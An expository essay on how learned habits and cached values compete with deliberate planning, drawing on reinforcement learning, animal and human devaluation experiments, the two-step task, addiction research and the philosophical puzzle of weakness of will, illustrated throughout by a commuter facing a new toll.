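# When Learned Policies Should Give Way to Deliberate Planning

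## How learned responses and planning choose an action

People, other animals and some machines choose actions in two broad ways. They can use responses shaped by past reward, or they can work out what each option would lead to and choose the best one. Learned responses are quick and usually work well, so people rely on them for much of ordinary life. But these responses can persist after conditions change, so that someone keeps making a choice they know has become bad. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have all studied this failure, and all face the practical question of when planning should replace learned responses.

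Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace the distinction between learned responses and planning to a dispute over rats in mazes. Stimulus-response theorists, who dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, held that learning strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. Edward Tolman argued instead that the rat forms a map of the maze. His view was supported by the finding that rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent learns to act from reward, later supplied exact versions of both ideas. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses both and must choose which to rely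 on when they favour different actions.

### A commuter and a new toll

A commuter can drive home by road A or road B. Over months of trips, she has learned to value road A at 10 and road B at 7, on a scale that combines time, money and annoyance. This morning a toll began on road A, so a trip that way is now worth 2. By the time she reaches the fork on her way home, she has read the toll notice and believes it.

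Four terms from reinforcement learning describe the commuter's position. A *reward* is the immediate worth of what happens, expressed as a number that can be negative. It depends on the agent's needs, so water is worth more to someone thirsty. A *value* is the total reward an agent can expect from an action onwards, including much later rewards. A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions, such as "at the fork, take A", or to probabilities of actions. A *model* is the agent's representation of what each action leads to and what the results are worth. The commuter has a learned policy if her mapping comes from past experience and she uses it without working out the consequences again.

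One way to build such a policy is to store a value for each action and take the action with the highest. Computer scientists call this method model-free, and the stored numbers cached values. After each trip a simple rule corrects the number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the cached value of the road she took, r is the reward from the trip, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between the reward and the cached value. With α = 0.1, the first trip after the toll moves road A from 10 to 10 + 0.1 × (2 − 10) = 9.2. The next three trips take it to 8.48, 7.83 and 7.25, and the fifth takes it to 6.72, below road B's 7 for the first time. If she chooses by cached values alone, she pays the toll five times. Each of those trips is worth 5 less than taking road B, so she loses 25 in total reward.

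The formula doesn't include what she read in the morning. The toll can lower Q only through r, which she receives only when she drives the road. Daw and colleagues explain that the stored number sums up long-run reward but keeps no record of the outcomes that produced it. A short, free journey and a long, beautiful one can both produce a 10, so the number alone can't show her how a toll should change it.

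The figure of five depends on α. At α = 0.5, a single trip brings road A down to 6. People may sometimes learn even faster. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose among four keys for points. The best account of their choices replaced the chosen key's old value with the latest reward, which amounts to α = 1. Even at α = 1, the commuter would need one bad trip.

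The correction takes longer when more steps separate a choice from its outcome. An agent usually cannot wait for every later reward before it updates the value of an early choice, so the standard method, temporal-difference learning, uses the stored value of the next situation to estimate the rewards still to come. Suppose the commuter commits to road A when she leaves the office car park, then passes a junction before reaching the toll booth. On the first evening, the junction still has its old value of 10 when she passes it, so the value of the car-park turn does not change. It starts to fall on the second evening, and at the same learning rate it takes thirteen trips to drop below 7.

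### The planning calculation

Planning, which computer scientists call model-based choice, starts from the model instead of a stored total. For each action the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the reward of each by its probability, and adds the products:

value of an action = Σ (probability of outcome × reward of outcome)

The commuter is certain about the toll, so road A comes to 1 × 2 = 2 and road B to 1 × 7 = 7. She takes road B on the first evening, before she has had a bad trip.

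Suppose she is less sure about the toll because it applies only on some evenings, with probability p. Road A is then worth 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p. At p = 0.25, road A is worth 8, so planning keeps her on it, as the learned response would. Road B is better only when p exceeds 0.375. Planning bases the choice on her current beliefs, so if she has misread the notice, her choice will follow the misreading as quickly as it would a correct reading.

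When a journey involves several choices, the calculation forms a tree. The present situation is the root, and each action opens a branch for each situation it might lead to. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best way to continue from each possible next situation, weighted by that situation's probability. Planning can also use new information about how places connect. Dolan and Dayan illustrate this with a maze devised by Tolman and a colleague, which has a short, a medium and a long path to the goal. A boulder blocks either the short path alone or a stretch that the short and medium paths share. After meeting the boulder, an animal with a map can work out whether the medium path is still open, whereas an animal with only cached values learns that the short path failed and tries the medium path next in either case.

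### Pavlovian responses

Some actions are Pavlovian responses, which come from neither method. People and animals approach cues that predict something good, and freeze or withdraw when a cue predicts something bad, whether or not the reaction helps. Dolan and Dayan suggest thinking of these responses as assumptions built in by evolution: approaching good things and avoiding bad ones works often enough that an animal doesn't have to learn each case.

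Suppose the commuter often buys bread at a bakery at the entrance to road A. Its lit sign has come to predict something good, and she drifts into the lane that leads towards it. She may also have a habit, a response that a situation triggers through repetition, whatever its outcome is now worth. Her left turn at the fork is an arbitrary movement that she learned by repetition, and with another home she would have learned to turn right. She has also learned what the sign predicts, but she did not have to learn to approach it. If the bakery moved to road B, her habit would still draw her towards road A, while the sign would draw her towards road B. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, a paper in the philosophy of action, warns that Pavlov's experiment misleads people on this point. The dogs learned that the bell meant food, but they did not have to learn to salivate.

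Pavlovian responses differ from learned actions in the response itself, so the prediction behind them can be of either kind. In one experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, rats had learned to shrink from a cue for unpleasantly strong salt. After the experimenters deprived them of salt, the rats approached the cue the first time they encountered it, before any new experience of salt could have changed a cached value. Where the difference between Pavlovian responses and learned actions does not matter, a wider term is useful. A *conditioned evaluation* is any learned liking, disliking or value that attaches to a cue or an action, such as road A's cached 10 or the appeal of the bakery sign.

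### What each method costs

Cached values require little computation at the moment of choice. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares them to a look-up table in which the agent reads off a value for each action and takes the action with the largest. On a drive with ten junctions and three turnings at each, that makes thirty look-ups. But there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes, and a planner that tried to value every one would take too long. It would also have to hold partly evaluated routes in working memory, which is small in people. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues conclude that no physical system can plan perfectly in a realistic environment. Every real planner stops the search early or samples from the possible paths, and Daw and colleagues add that errors build up with each further step of the search.

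Caching is fast but needs more experience to learn. Each reward corrects one stored number by a fraction, and the corrections reach earlier choices only over repeated attempts, as in the thirteen trips from the car park. A planner that learns a new fact about a road can use it at once in every route that includes the road. In Daw and colleagues' simulations, the planning method was therefore more certain than caching early in training, when both had little experience. However, a planner needs a model, which it must learn or be given.

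A Pavlovian response takes almost no time and requires no practice of the movement itself, although the agent still has to learn what a cue predicts. But the agent has only a small set of these reactions, and they do not adjust when approach turns out to be harmful.

### When the methods disagree

On the first evening of the toll, the commuter's cached values favour road A and her planning favours road B, but she can take only one. *Arbitration* is the process or rule that determines whether cached values or planning controls the action. It may happen unconsciously in a brain or follow a rule that an engineer wrote for a machine.

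An *override* occurs when planning replaces the action that the learned response would have produced. If the commuter takes road B on the first evening because she has worked out the cost of the toll, she has overridden the response. If she takes it on the sixth evening because the cached value has dropped to 6.72, she has not overridden anything, because the learned response itself has changed. An override is not always an improvement, since a driver who acts on a false rumour of a toll overrides a good response.

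Her *better judgement* is the verdict she reaches on which option is best after considering everything she takes to be relevant. This can include more than a calculation of journey costs, such as a promise to collect a friend who lives on road A. The verdict can be mistaken and still be her better judgement, because the term describes how she reached it.

*Weakness of will*, which philosophers also call *akrasia*, is acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. A commuter who turns into road A while thinking about dinner has made a slip, and probably not an intentional choice. If she instead looks at the fork, judges road B better, and still turns into road A on purpose with nothing forcing her, she may be showing weakness of will. Whether anyone can really do this is a separate puzzle. The same cached value of 10 may drive the action in both cases, so an observer cannot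 tell from the mechanism alone which description fits.

### Three distinctions that only partly line up

Fast versus slow, habitual versus goal-directed, and model-free versus model-based are three different distinctions, although writers often treat them as one. Fast and slow, or System 1 and System 2, describe how quickly a process runs, how much effort it takes, and how easily another task disrupts it. Habitual and goal-directed describe behaviour. Experimenters tell them apart by changing what an outcome is worth, or whether the action still produces it, and watching whether the animal adjusts. Model-free and model-based describe what an algorithm computes. A Pavlovian response is fast but is not a habit, and planning can also be fast, as when someone chooses between two roads with known tolls.

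Equating habits with cached values is especially problematic, although both persist after an outcome loses its value. Miller and colleagues object that an older tradition in psychology takes habits to form through repetition, whether or not reward follows. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* likewise describes habits as associations in memory through which a context directly brings a response to mind. Such a habit contains no estimate of value. *Habits without values* presents a computational model of this idea, which strengthens whichever actions the agent has recently taken. The model reproduces the standard signs of habit, including insensitivity to changes in an outcome's value.

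Miller and colleagues think evidence from the brain supports the same view. Damage to different regions of the striatum and prefrontal cortex disrupts either habitual or goal-directed behaviour fairly selectively. But signals of model-free and model-based value largely overlap, mostly in regions that support goal-directed behaviour. The algorithms also have no sharp boundary between them. A planner may search two junctions ahead and use a cached value for the rest of the road. It may also store predictions of which places usually follow which, and so keep some flexibility without searching a tree. Miller and colleagues therefore place model-free and model-based learning together in one value-based system, with value-free habits outside it. They concede that rival theories often address different experiments, which makes it hard to tell which theories conflict.

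Recent human studies give the proposal some support. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants who learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture in a set. Every picture had two wrong keys, so anyone who learns values should come to avoid the wrong key that has failed more often. People did so with small sets, but with six pictures, too many to hold in working memory, the avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that included sets of this size. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever response the person had made, right or wrong. The slow process would perform at chance by itself, but when working memory steers enough choices towards good options, the slow process ends up repeating them, and in simple tasks the result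 looks just like value learning. Collins does not rule out that people also learn cached values in other settings, and short blocks of key presses are quite different from months of commuting.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much reward it earned. More frequent choice produced stronger habits, which had little relation to value-based measures of habit. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports a similar tendency to repeat actions, independent of their value, when people make several choices in a row. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, offer another rival account, arguing that habits are whole sequences of actions which a goal-directed process selects as a unit. On their view, the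 commuter might deliberately choose "drive home" and then make each turn without evaluating it.

The two accounts predict different behaviour for the commuter. If she acts on a cached value, each toll weakens the response, and five bad trips end it. If she acts from a value-free habit, the simplest form of the update replaces r with 1 every time she takes road A, however the trip went. A habit strength of 0.9 then rises to 0.94 over the same five trips. Taking road B weakens this habit, but paying the toll does not. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, the better of two actions became the worse one after 1,000 trials. The value-based system soon registered the change, but the habit system kept favouring the old action until the agent had consistently chosen the new one for some time.

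## Finding out whether a learned response drives the behaviour

Suppose the commuter takes road A again on the third evening of the toll. Her cached value for road A may still be higher than for road B, she may turn out of habit, or the bakery sign may draw her into the lane. She may also have decided, after thinking it over, that fresh bread is worth the toll. Each explanation predicts the same left turn, so an observer has to change something in the situation and see whether her behaviour changes. Psychologists have developed three ways to do this, mostly with rats and birds. To see how they work, suppose she takes road A only to buy bread.

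### Devaluing the outcome

In outcome devaluation, the investigator makes the outcome less attractive and checks whether the agent still works for it. Suppose a colleague shares a loaf from the bakery at lunch, and it makes the commuter sick. If she plans her drive home, she predicts that road A leads to that bread, which she no longer wants, and takes road B that evening. If she relies on a cached value or a habit, she still takes road A. For Dolan and Dayan, a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the agent must want that outcome at the moment of choice. If she still takes road A for the bread, her action fails at least one of these conditions.

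Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced the standard version of the test in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, which gave each group an aversion to one kind. When the rats could press the lever again, those averse to the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference, and the rats must have known which pellets the lever produced.

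*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes how a recent experiment created such an aversion. The experimenters gave rats one food for 15 minutes, then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On alternate days, the rats got another food and a harmless injection. The experimenters repeated this two-day cycle five times and kept the levers out of reach so that the rats could not learn that pressing itself led to sickness.

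The lever delivers nothing during the test, an arrangement psychologists call extinction, because an animal could update its cached value after even one pellet it has come to dislike. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as often as other rats while the levers delivered nothing. They pressed less once pellets arrived again, as animals relying on cached values would.

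Adams showed in 1982 that the result depends on practice. After the pellets lost their value, rats that had earned 100 of them pressed less, while rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose pellets were still good. Many psychologists conclude that a planned action turns into a habit with repetition. Training conditions also matter. Dolan and Dayan note that habits emerge most readily when an animal has a single action, a single outcome and an interval schedule, on which food becomes available after some time has passed. Pressing faster then earns little extra food, so the animal gets only weak evidence that its pressing produces the food.

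If a rat keeps pressing the lever, the investigator first has to check that the devaluation worked. Visits to the food tray are a useful check. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, the rats pressed the lever as much as before but visited the tray less often, which showed that they had come to dislike the food.

Even in a sound experiment, persistent pressing does not show whether a rat is using a cached value or a value-free habit. The rat may also keep pressing because it plans poorly, even if its habit is no stronger than usual. A rat that stops pressing may still have a habit that its planning has overridden. Quick adjustment does not prove that an animal has planned either, since the salt-deprived rats in the earlier experiment changed a Pavlovian response on their first encounter with the cue.

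### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Some outcomes, such as money, are difficult to make unpleasant. An investigator can instead leave the outcome as attractive as ever and remove the agent's reason for acting. Suppose the bakery starts to deliver a loaf to the commuter's house every evening, whichever road she takes. She still wants bread, but road A no longer helps her get it. Psychologists call this contingency degradation, and a simple difference expresses how much the action contributes:

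ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and never otherwise, ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter then adds free food in 5% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to 0. Pressing still produces food as often as before, but the rat now gets food just as often without pressing. A goal-directed animal responds by pressing less, and Miller and colleagues describe insensitivity to this change as another sign of habit.

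The test has a weakness that devaluation avoids. A rat can learn about the free food only by receiving it, and a learner with cached values can use that experience too. Its value for pressing stays the same, but its value for waiting rises with each free pellet until the two are equal. Planning and caching may therefore differ only in how quickly the animal reduces its pressing. With people, the investigator can announce the change, and a person who adjusts before receiving anything free must have used the announcement.

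Free food also reduces hunger, and a rat that is eating at the tray can't press. Experimenters therefore train a rat on two levers that earn different foods, then give away only one of the foods. If the rat were only less hungry or busy eating, it would press both levers less. A larger drop on the lever whose food is now free is better evidence that the rat knows what each lever contributes, although the rat may also have tired of that food.

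### Making the response cost the reward

The third test, which psychologists call an omission procedure, withholds the reward when the agent makes the learned response. The bakery now delivers bread only on evenings when the commuter has stayed off road A, so she loses the loaf if she drives past the sign. Her cached value for road A would fall towards zero over several trips, while the value of road B would rise. A value-free habit would last until she had planned her way down road B often enough to weaken it. But losing the bread would not directly correct a Pavlovian tendency to approach the sign.

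The best-known omission experiment grew out of a discovery about pigeons. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts how Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, shortly before grain arrived in a feeder below it. The birds did not have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of the 70 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, and most began between the 20th and the 40th. Pigeons in control groups, where the light did not come before food, did not reliably peck.

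David and Harriet Williams made each peck at the lit key cancel the grain, so a pigeon could have had all the grain by not pecking the key. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reports that the birds in the first experiment never completely stopped pecking, and that only one of them collected more than 90% of the available food. In the same paper, simulated birds that could not withhold pecks lost almost half of the 50 rewards in each session and did not improve.

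A simple calculation shows why the pecking could settle at an intermediate level. If the bird pecks with probability p when the key lights up, food follows the light with probability 1 − p. The simplest assumption is that the bird pecks exactly as often as it expects food. In the long run p = 1 − p, so p is 0.5 and the bird loses half its meals. Whenever it holds back, the grain arrives and strengthens the prediction that makes it peck. Real birds differ in how strongly they respond to a prediction, which would move the balance up or down.

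Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, gave 40 hungry chicks a similar problem. He tested them one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved whenever the chick did and in the same direction. For 20 of them the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so walking 10 centimetres towards the cup left the chick 10 centimetres further from it, and walking 10 centimetres away brought the cup 10 centimetres closer. For the other 20 the cup moved half as far as the chick, so walking 10 centimetres towards it closed the gap by 5. These chicks did well, but the chicks that had to walk away from the food to reach it mostly kept chasing it.

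Persistence alone does not show that these responses are Pavlovian. A value-free habit also persists regardless of its results, and Hershberger's chicks already knew the cup, so they had probably walked up to it and eaten many times. How the response begins is better evidence. Brown and Jenkins's pigeons started to peck although pecking had never earned them anything, so they had no rewarded action to repeat.

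Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, prevented earlier practice by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so the birds had never approached or touched food or water by themselves. Under an omission procedure, the chicks still approached a lit key that predicted food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do this when the key predicted sand, or when it was unrelated to food and water. Because the chicks had no earlier approach to repeat, a habit cannot explain how the response began.

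An omission procedure is less informative when the agent stops making the response. A planner would stop, but a learner with cached values would also stop after losing enough meals. The investigator therefore has to look at how quickly the agent stopped and whether it lost any meals first.

### Why a response that has stopped can return

Omission and extinction both stop many learned responses, but this does not show that the learning has gone. The update rule for cached values, however, would erase most of it. Suppose a cue has a value of 10 and then appears 30 times without reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, its value falls to 10 × 0.9^30, or about 0.4. If the agent had stored only that value, very little would remain to drive the response.

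The psychologist Mark Bouton and his colleagues have shown over several decades that much of the original learning remains after a behaviour stops. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food in one chamber. The experimenters then move it to a second chamber, with a different smell and floor, where pressing produces no food, and it gradually stops. When they return it to the first chamber, it starts pressing again, although the lever still produces no food. The same happens with fear. A rat learns to freeze at a tone that comes before a shock, then hears the tone many times without a shock in another chamber. When it hears the tone in the original chamber, it freezes again. Psychologists call this return *renewal*.

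Bouton proposes that extinction adds a second memory and leaves the first largely intact. The rat has learned both that pressing the lever brings food and that it doesn't, and its surroundings help determine which memory it uses. Responses often return, though less strongly than in the first chamber, in a third chamber where the rat has neither earned food nor failed to earn it. The original learning seems to carry over to new places more easily than the extinction does. A cached-value account could explain the return in the first chamber by supposing that the rat stores a separate value for the lever in each chamber, so that extinction in the second leaves the first value unchanged. But that wouldn't by itself explain the return in the third. Extinguished responses also recover with time alone.

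These results make it risky to say that a conditioned evaluation has been erased. If the commuter loses her taste for the bakery during a month at another office, its sign may attract her as strongly as before on her first evening back. Similarly, a fear treated in the clinic may return when the patient goes home. Treating the fear where it occurs, or in several places, can reduce this renewal but doesn't reliably prevent it. Investigators should repeat a test in the original setting before deciding that a response has gone.

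### Looking for habits in people

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence from several fields and conclude that places, times of day and preceding actions trigger habits directly, without an active goal. In one field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of that habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate. This difference fits a response that depends on its setting. But participants reported the strength of their own habits, and people have limited insight into what triggers their actions.

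Laboratory evidence should be cleaner, and for some years it seemed to match the findings in rats. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing, much like Adams's rats.

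Other researchers have had great difficulty repeating this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits through long training. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to either wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times, and then the experimenters disconnected one electrode. The students cut their responses to the signal for that electrode by an average of 74% and barely changed their responses to the other signal. The amount of practice made no significant difference. A version with loud noises and 72 people, some of whom practised 96 times with each signal, had a similar result.

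Another experiment used coins that lost their value in a pretend stock market crash. Participants held back from the worthless coins equally well whether they had seen the signal 32 times or 160 times. The last two experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, people who trained for three days pressed 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for those who trained for one day, but the two groups were equally sensitive to the change in the snacks. In Amsterdam, people who trained longer more often reported pressing without having to remember to, but they behaved no differently.

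A null result can mean that the training was too short, as de Wit and colleagues acknowledge. They also saw some pressing for devalued outcomes in every experiment, which could come from habits that formed early. But larger studies have also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. Pool and colleagues ran the procedure in several laboratories and found no effect of training length in their preregistered analysis. Gera and colleagues repeated it in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had done, and also found no effect.

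Both teams still argued that the procedure does create habits. When they sorted participants by how much each had adjusted, most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted. Perhaps one day was enough to form a habit, so three days could add nothing more.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. A person who is full knows that she will be hungry later, and nobody was going to make her eat what she earned during the test. To remove this possibility, they replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 adjusted strongly, and most of the rest adjusted to some degree. Longer training did not make the students less flexible. Of the 52 students with three days of training, 40 fell into the more flexible group,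 compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone forms a full-strength habit on the first day.

They also found that people who reported liking the devalued reward more tended to keep pressing for it, in the new data and in both older datasets. The correlations were modest, at 0.32, 0.20 and 0.28, so leftover desire explains some of the persistence but probably not most of it. Liking ratings are a rough measure, though, and a person who has misunderstood the instructions may give misleading ones.

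### Forcing people to respond quickly

In most of the failed experiments people had time to think, which could hide a habit because they could override a response before anyone saw it. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tried to detect the response earlier. They trained 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols, over 4,000 trials on four days. Then they swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. The same people also did the task with other symbols that they had barely practised.

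People took about 44 trials to learn the swapped keys after four days of training and about 40 after minimal practice, a difference well within chance. The effect of practice appeared when the experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, they could only guess. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, people with four days of practice often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, they made this error 25 percentage points more often with the well-practised symbols than with the barely practised ones. In the next 300 milliseconds, the gap shrank to 7 points.

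Hardwick and colleagues explain the pattern as a race. The old response is ready at time T_A and the correct new one at a later time T_B, and both times vary from trial to trial. Whichever response is ready when the person has to move is the one that appears, and the new response replaces the old one as soon as it is available. If t is the moment of movement and the two times are independent, then

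P(old response) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

Suppose that at 450 milliseconds the old response is ready on 90% of trials and the new one on 40%. The person presses the old key when only the old response is ready, which happens on 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of trials. By 800 milliseconds the new response might be ready on 98% of trials, so the error almost disappears. After four days of practice, this model fitted 17 of the 22 people better than a model without a habit. After minimal practice, the model without a habit fitted better for 21 of the 22. Further practice made the old response ready sooner, which lengthened the period in which people could press the old key by mistake.

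People therefore do form strong stimulus-response links, but usually replace the response before they act on it. Even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds, well-practised people still made more of these errors, so it isn't quite right that the effect vanishes when people have enough time, though later accounts of the experiment often say so.

However, the experiment changed which key was correct and not what any outcome was worth, so it could not show that people press for something they no longer want. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change directly in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* Two groups of nearly 30 people had the same 1,440 training trials over six sessions. They played a character called Sam, who contacted organisations by phone or bicycle to meet people or visit the countryside. One group then learned that two organisations had switched how they preferred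 to be contacted. The other learned that Sam was bored with one of the two rewards, and had to stop responding to the organisations that led to it. Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The group with the switched responses replicated Hardwick's result. With the least time, people were right on 89% of trials with unchanged organisations and 64% with switched ones, and presses of the old response fell by about 27 percentage points as time increased. In the devaluation group, presses for the unwanted reward rose slightly with more time, though much of the rise came from two participants who seemed to be doing the opposite of what they were instructed to do.

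People under time pressure also failed to press when they should have, so the raw count may hide a tendency to respond to the wrong organisations. Rafei and colleagues therefore measured how well people distinguished wanted from unwanted rewards. People did this slightly better with more time, but the improvement was far smaller than in the other group. Some may also have forgotten which organisation led to which reward, since scores on a memory test fell from 93% to 79% over the week. Everyone trained for the same number of sessions, so the study can't show how much of either effect came from practice.

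Holding back a response may be easier than replacing it with a different one. De Wit and colleagues ended their Amsterdam experiment with a test in which each picture stayed on the screen for only 0.8 seconds. Participants pressed for the wanted snack on about 22 of 27 occasions and for the other snack on fewer than 3, however long they had trained. Time pressure exposes old responses most clearly when people must do something new in the same situation, like the commuter who has to turn right where she used to turn left.

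### The two-step task

Researchers have also tried to measure planning and caching from ordinary choices, without devaluing anything. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task for this purpose. On every trial, a person chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to situation X with probability 0.7 and otherwise to Y. Option B usually leads to Y and otherwise to X. In X or Y the person makes a second choice, which may pay. The chances of payment drift slowly, so it helps to keep learning.

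The informative trials are the unusual ones. Suppose someone chooses A, arrives in Y against the odds, and wins. A learner with cached values credits the action it took, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner credits Y and asks how best to return there. If X and Y both had a value of 0.5 and the win raises Y to 0.6, the planner calculates

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

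value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner switches to B. Researchers therefore count how often people repeat their first choice after wins and losses, on usual and unusual trials. In the 2011 experiment, a win made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as caching predicts, but less so when the route had been unusual, as planning predicts. Many later studies used the task to score each person on both methods, and related the scores to compulsive behaviour and other psychiatric symptoms.

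Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare disputed this reading in 2020. They suspected that many participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for each rule. With these instructions, people chose almost entirely as planners would, and showed little or no sign of caching. Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated agents that only planned but had a wrong model of the task. Such an agent might believe that option A is unlucky and lowers its chance of winning wherever it ends up. If it then won after choosing A, it would raise its estimate of A and choose A more often, which looks like caching in the usual analysis.

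The dispute is about what the score measures, and it doesn't show that people never use cached values. Clear instructions make planning easier, so they could also lead people to rely less on caching. But there is a separate reason to doubt that the caching score measures habit. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that gave the same people both the two-step task and a devaluation test. People who planned more in the two-step task were more sensitive to devaluation, but their caching score was unrelated to this sensitivity. This fits Miller and colleagues' distinction between cached values and habits. An investigator can use the task as evidence of how much a person plans, provided the person understands it, but a low planning score does not show what drives the choices that planning doesn't explain.

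### When the agent has another goal

A person may also ignore the loss of one outcome because she is pursuing another. The psychologist Lee Hogarth has pressed this point against the popular theory that addiction is a drug habit which no longer depends on the drug's value. He argues that people with addictions mostly choose drugs for a purpose, often to relieve distress, and that the drug is worth more to them when they feel bad. In experiments by Hogarth and his colleagues, a sad mood made some drinkers more likely to choose alcohol over food, especially those who said that they drank to cope. A fixed habit would give no reason to expect this. (Agnes Moors extends the idea of competing goals to a general theory of behaviour that seems irrational.)

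An experiment by Hogarth and Chase shows how easily a test can miss such a goal. They let smokers smoke until they had had enough, then presented cues for tobacco. The smokers kept responding at a high rate. This looks like insensitivity to devaluation, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that the smokers knew they would want a cigarette again later, so it was sensible to earn more. The cues may also have had a Pavlovian effect, since cues for a reward often increase responding for it even after it has lost its value.

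Experiments on rats have not settled whether a learned response drives drug seeking in general. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressed less for alcohol after free access to it, even when they had worked for it in at least 100 sessions. However, *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports that rats trained on an interval schedule kept pressing after alcohol was devalued, while rats trained on a ratio schedule, where the reward depends on the number of presses, pressed less. The direct comparison between the two schedules was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the schedule made the difference.

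An investigator can tell a habit from behaviour that serves another goal by making the outcome useless for that goal. If smokers could neither keep the cigarettes nor smoke them later, those who were stockpiling would stop. Turning the outcome into a loss, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did with money, rules out more goals at once. The investigator also has to check each person's liking for the outcome separately, because an average fall can hide people who want it as much as ever. If the suspected goal is relief from distress, the investigator can relieve the distress another way and see whether the person then chooses the drug less.

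The same approach works for the commuter. If she still takes road A after the bread has made her sick, she may be going there to see a friend who works at the bakery. The investigator could tell the commuter which evenings her friend has off. If she takes road B on those evenings, she was also planning when she took road A.

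## Explaining action against one's better judgement

Suppose the investigator has ruled out every other goal, and the commuter still turns into road A against her better judgement. A test might show that a cached value or a habit produced the turn, but it wouldn't explain how she could freely choose what she believed to be worse. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, whose Socrates held that nobody does it. Recent accounts draw on psychology and reinforcement learning, and they imply different advice about how she could stop.

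### An inconsistent set of claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) introduces the puzzle with three people. Julie picks an option she knows costs more, and Jimmy picks a dessert he knows is less healthy. Neither choice is strange, since each presumably thinks the option better overall. Joseph, however, does one thing while convinced that another is better all things considered. Many people would suspect that Joseph didn't really believe the other option was better.

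Donald Davidson gave the puzzle its modern form in 1970. He found two principles plausible, and together they seem to rule out something that people apparently do:

1. If someone wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, she will do x if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If someone judges that x is better than y, she wants to do x more than y.
3. People sometimes judge that x is better than y, believe they are free to do either, and intentionally do y.

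Let x be taking road B and y be taking road A. By the second claim, the commuter wants to take road B more than road A. By the first, she will take road B if she intentionally takes either road. But the third claim allows her to take road A. Solving the puzzle requires rejecting one of the claims or showing that they don't really conflict. Some philosophers write "try to do" instead of "do", so that a closed road does not count as an exception.

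The moral philosopher R. M. Hare rejected the third claim. He argued that judgements about what one ought to do are meant to guide action, so they must settle what to do. The commuter's judgement therefore commits her to a command to herself, "Let me take road B." Sincerely accepting such a command means carrying it out if one can. If she takes road A, either she was unable to do otherwise or she did not really judge that she ought to take road B. She may have meant only that most people would say she ought to.

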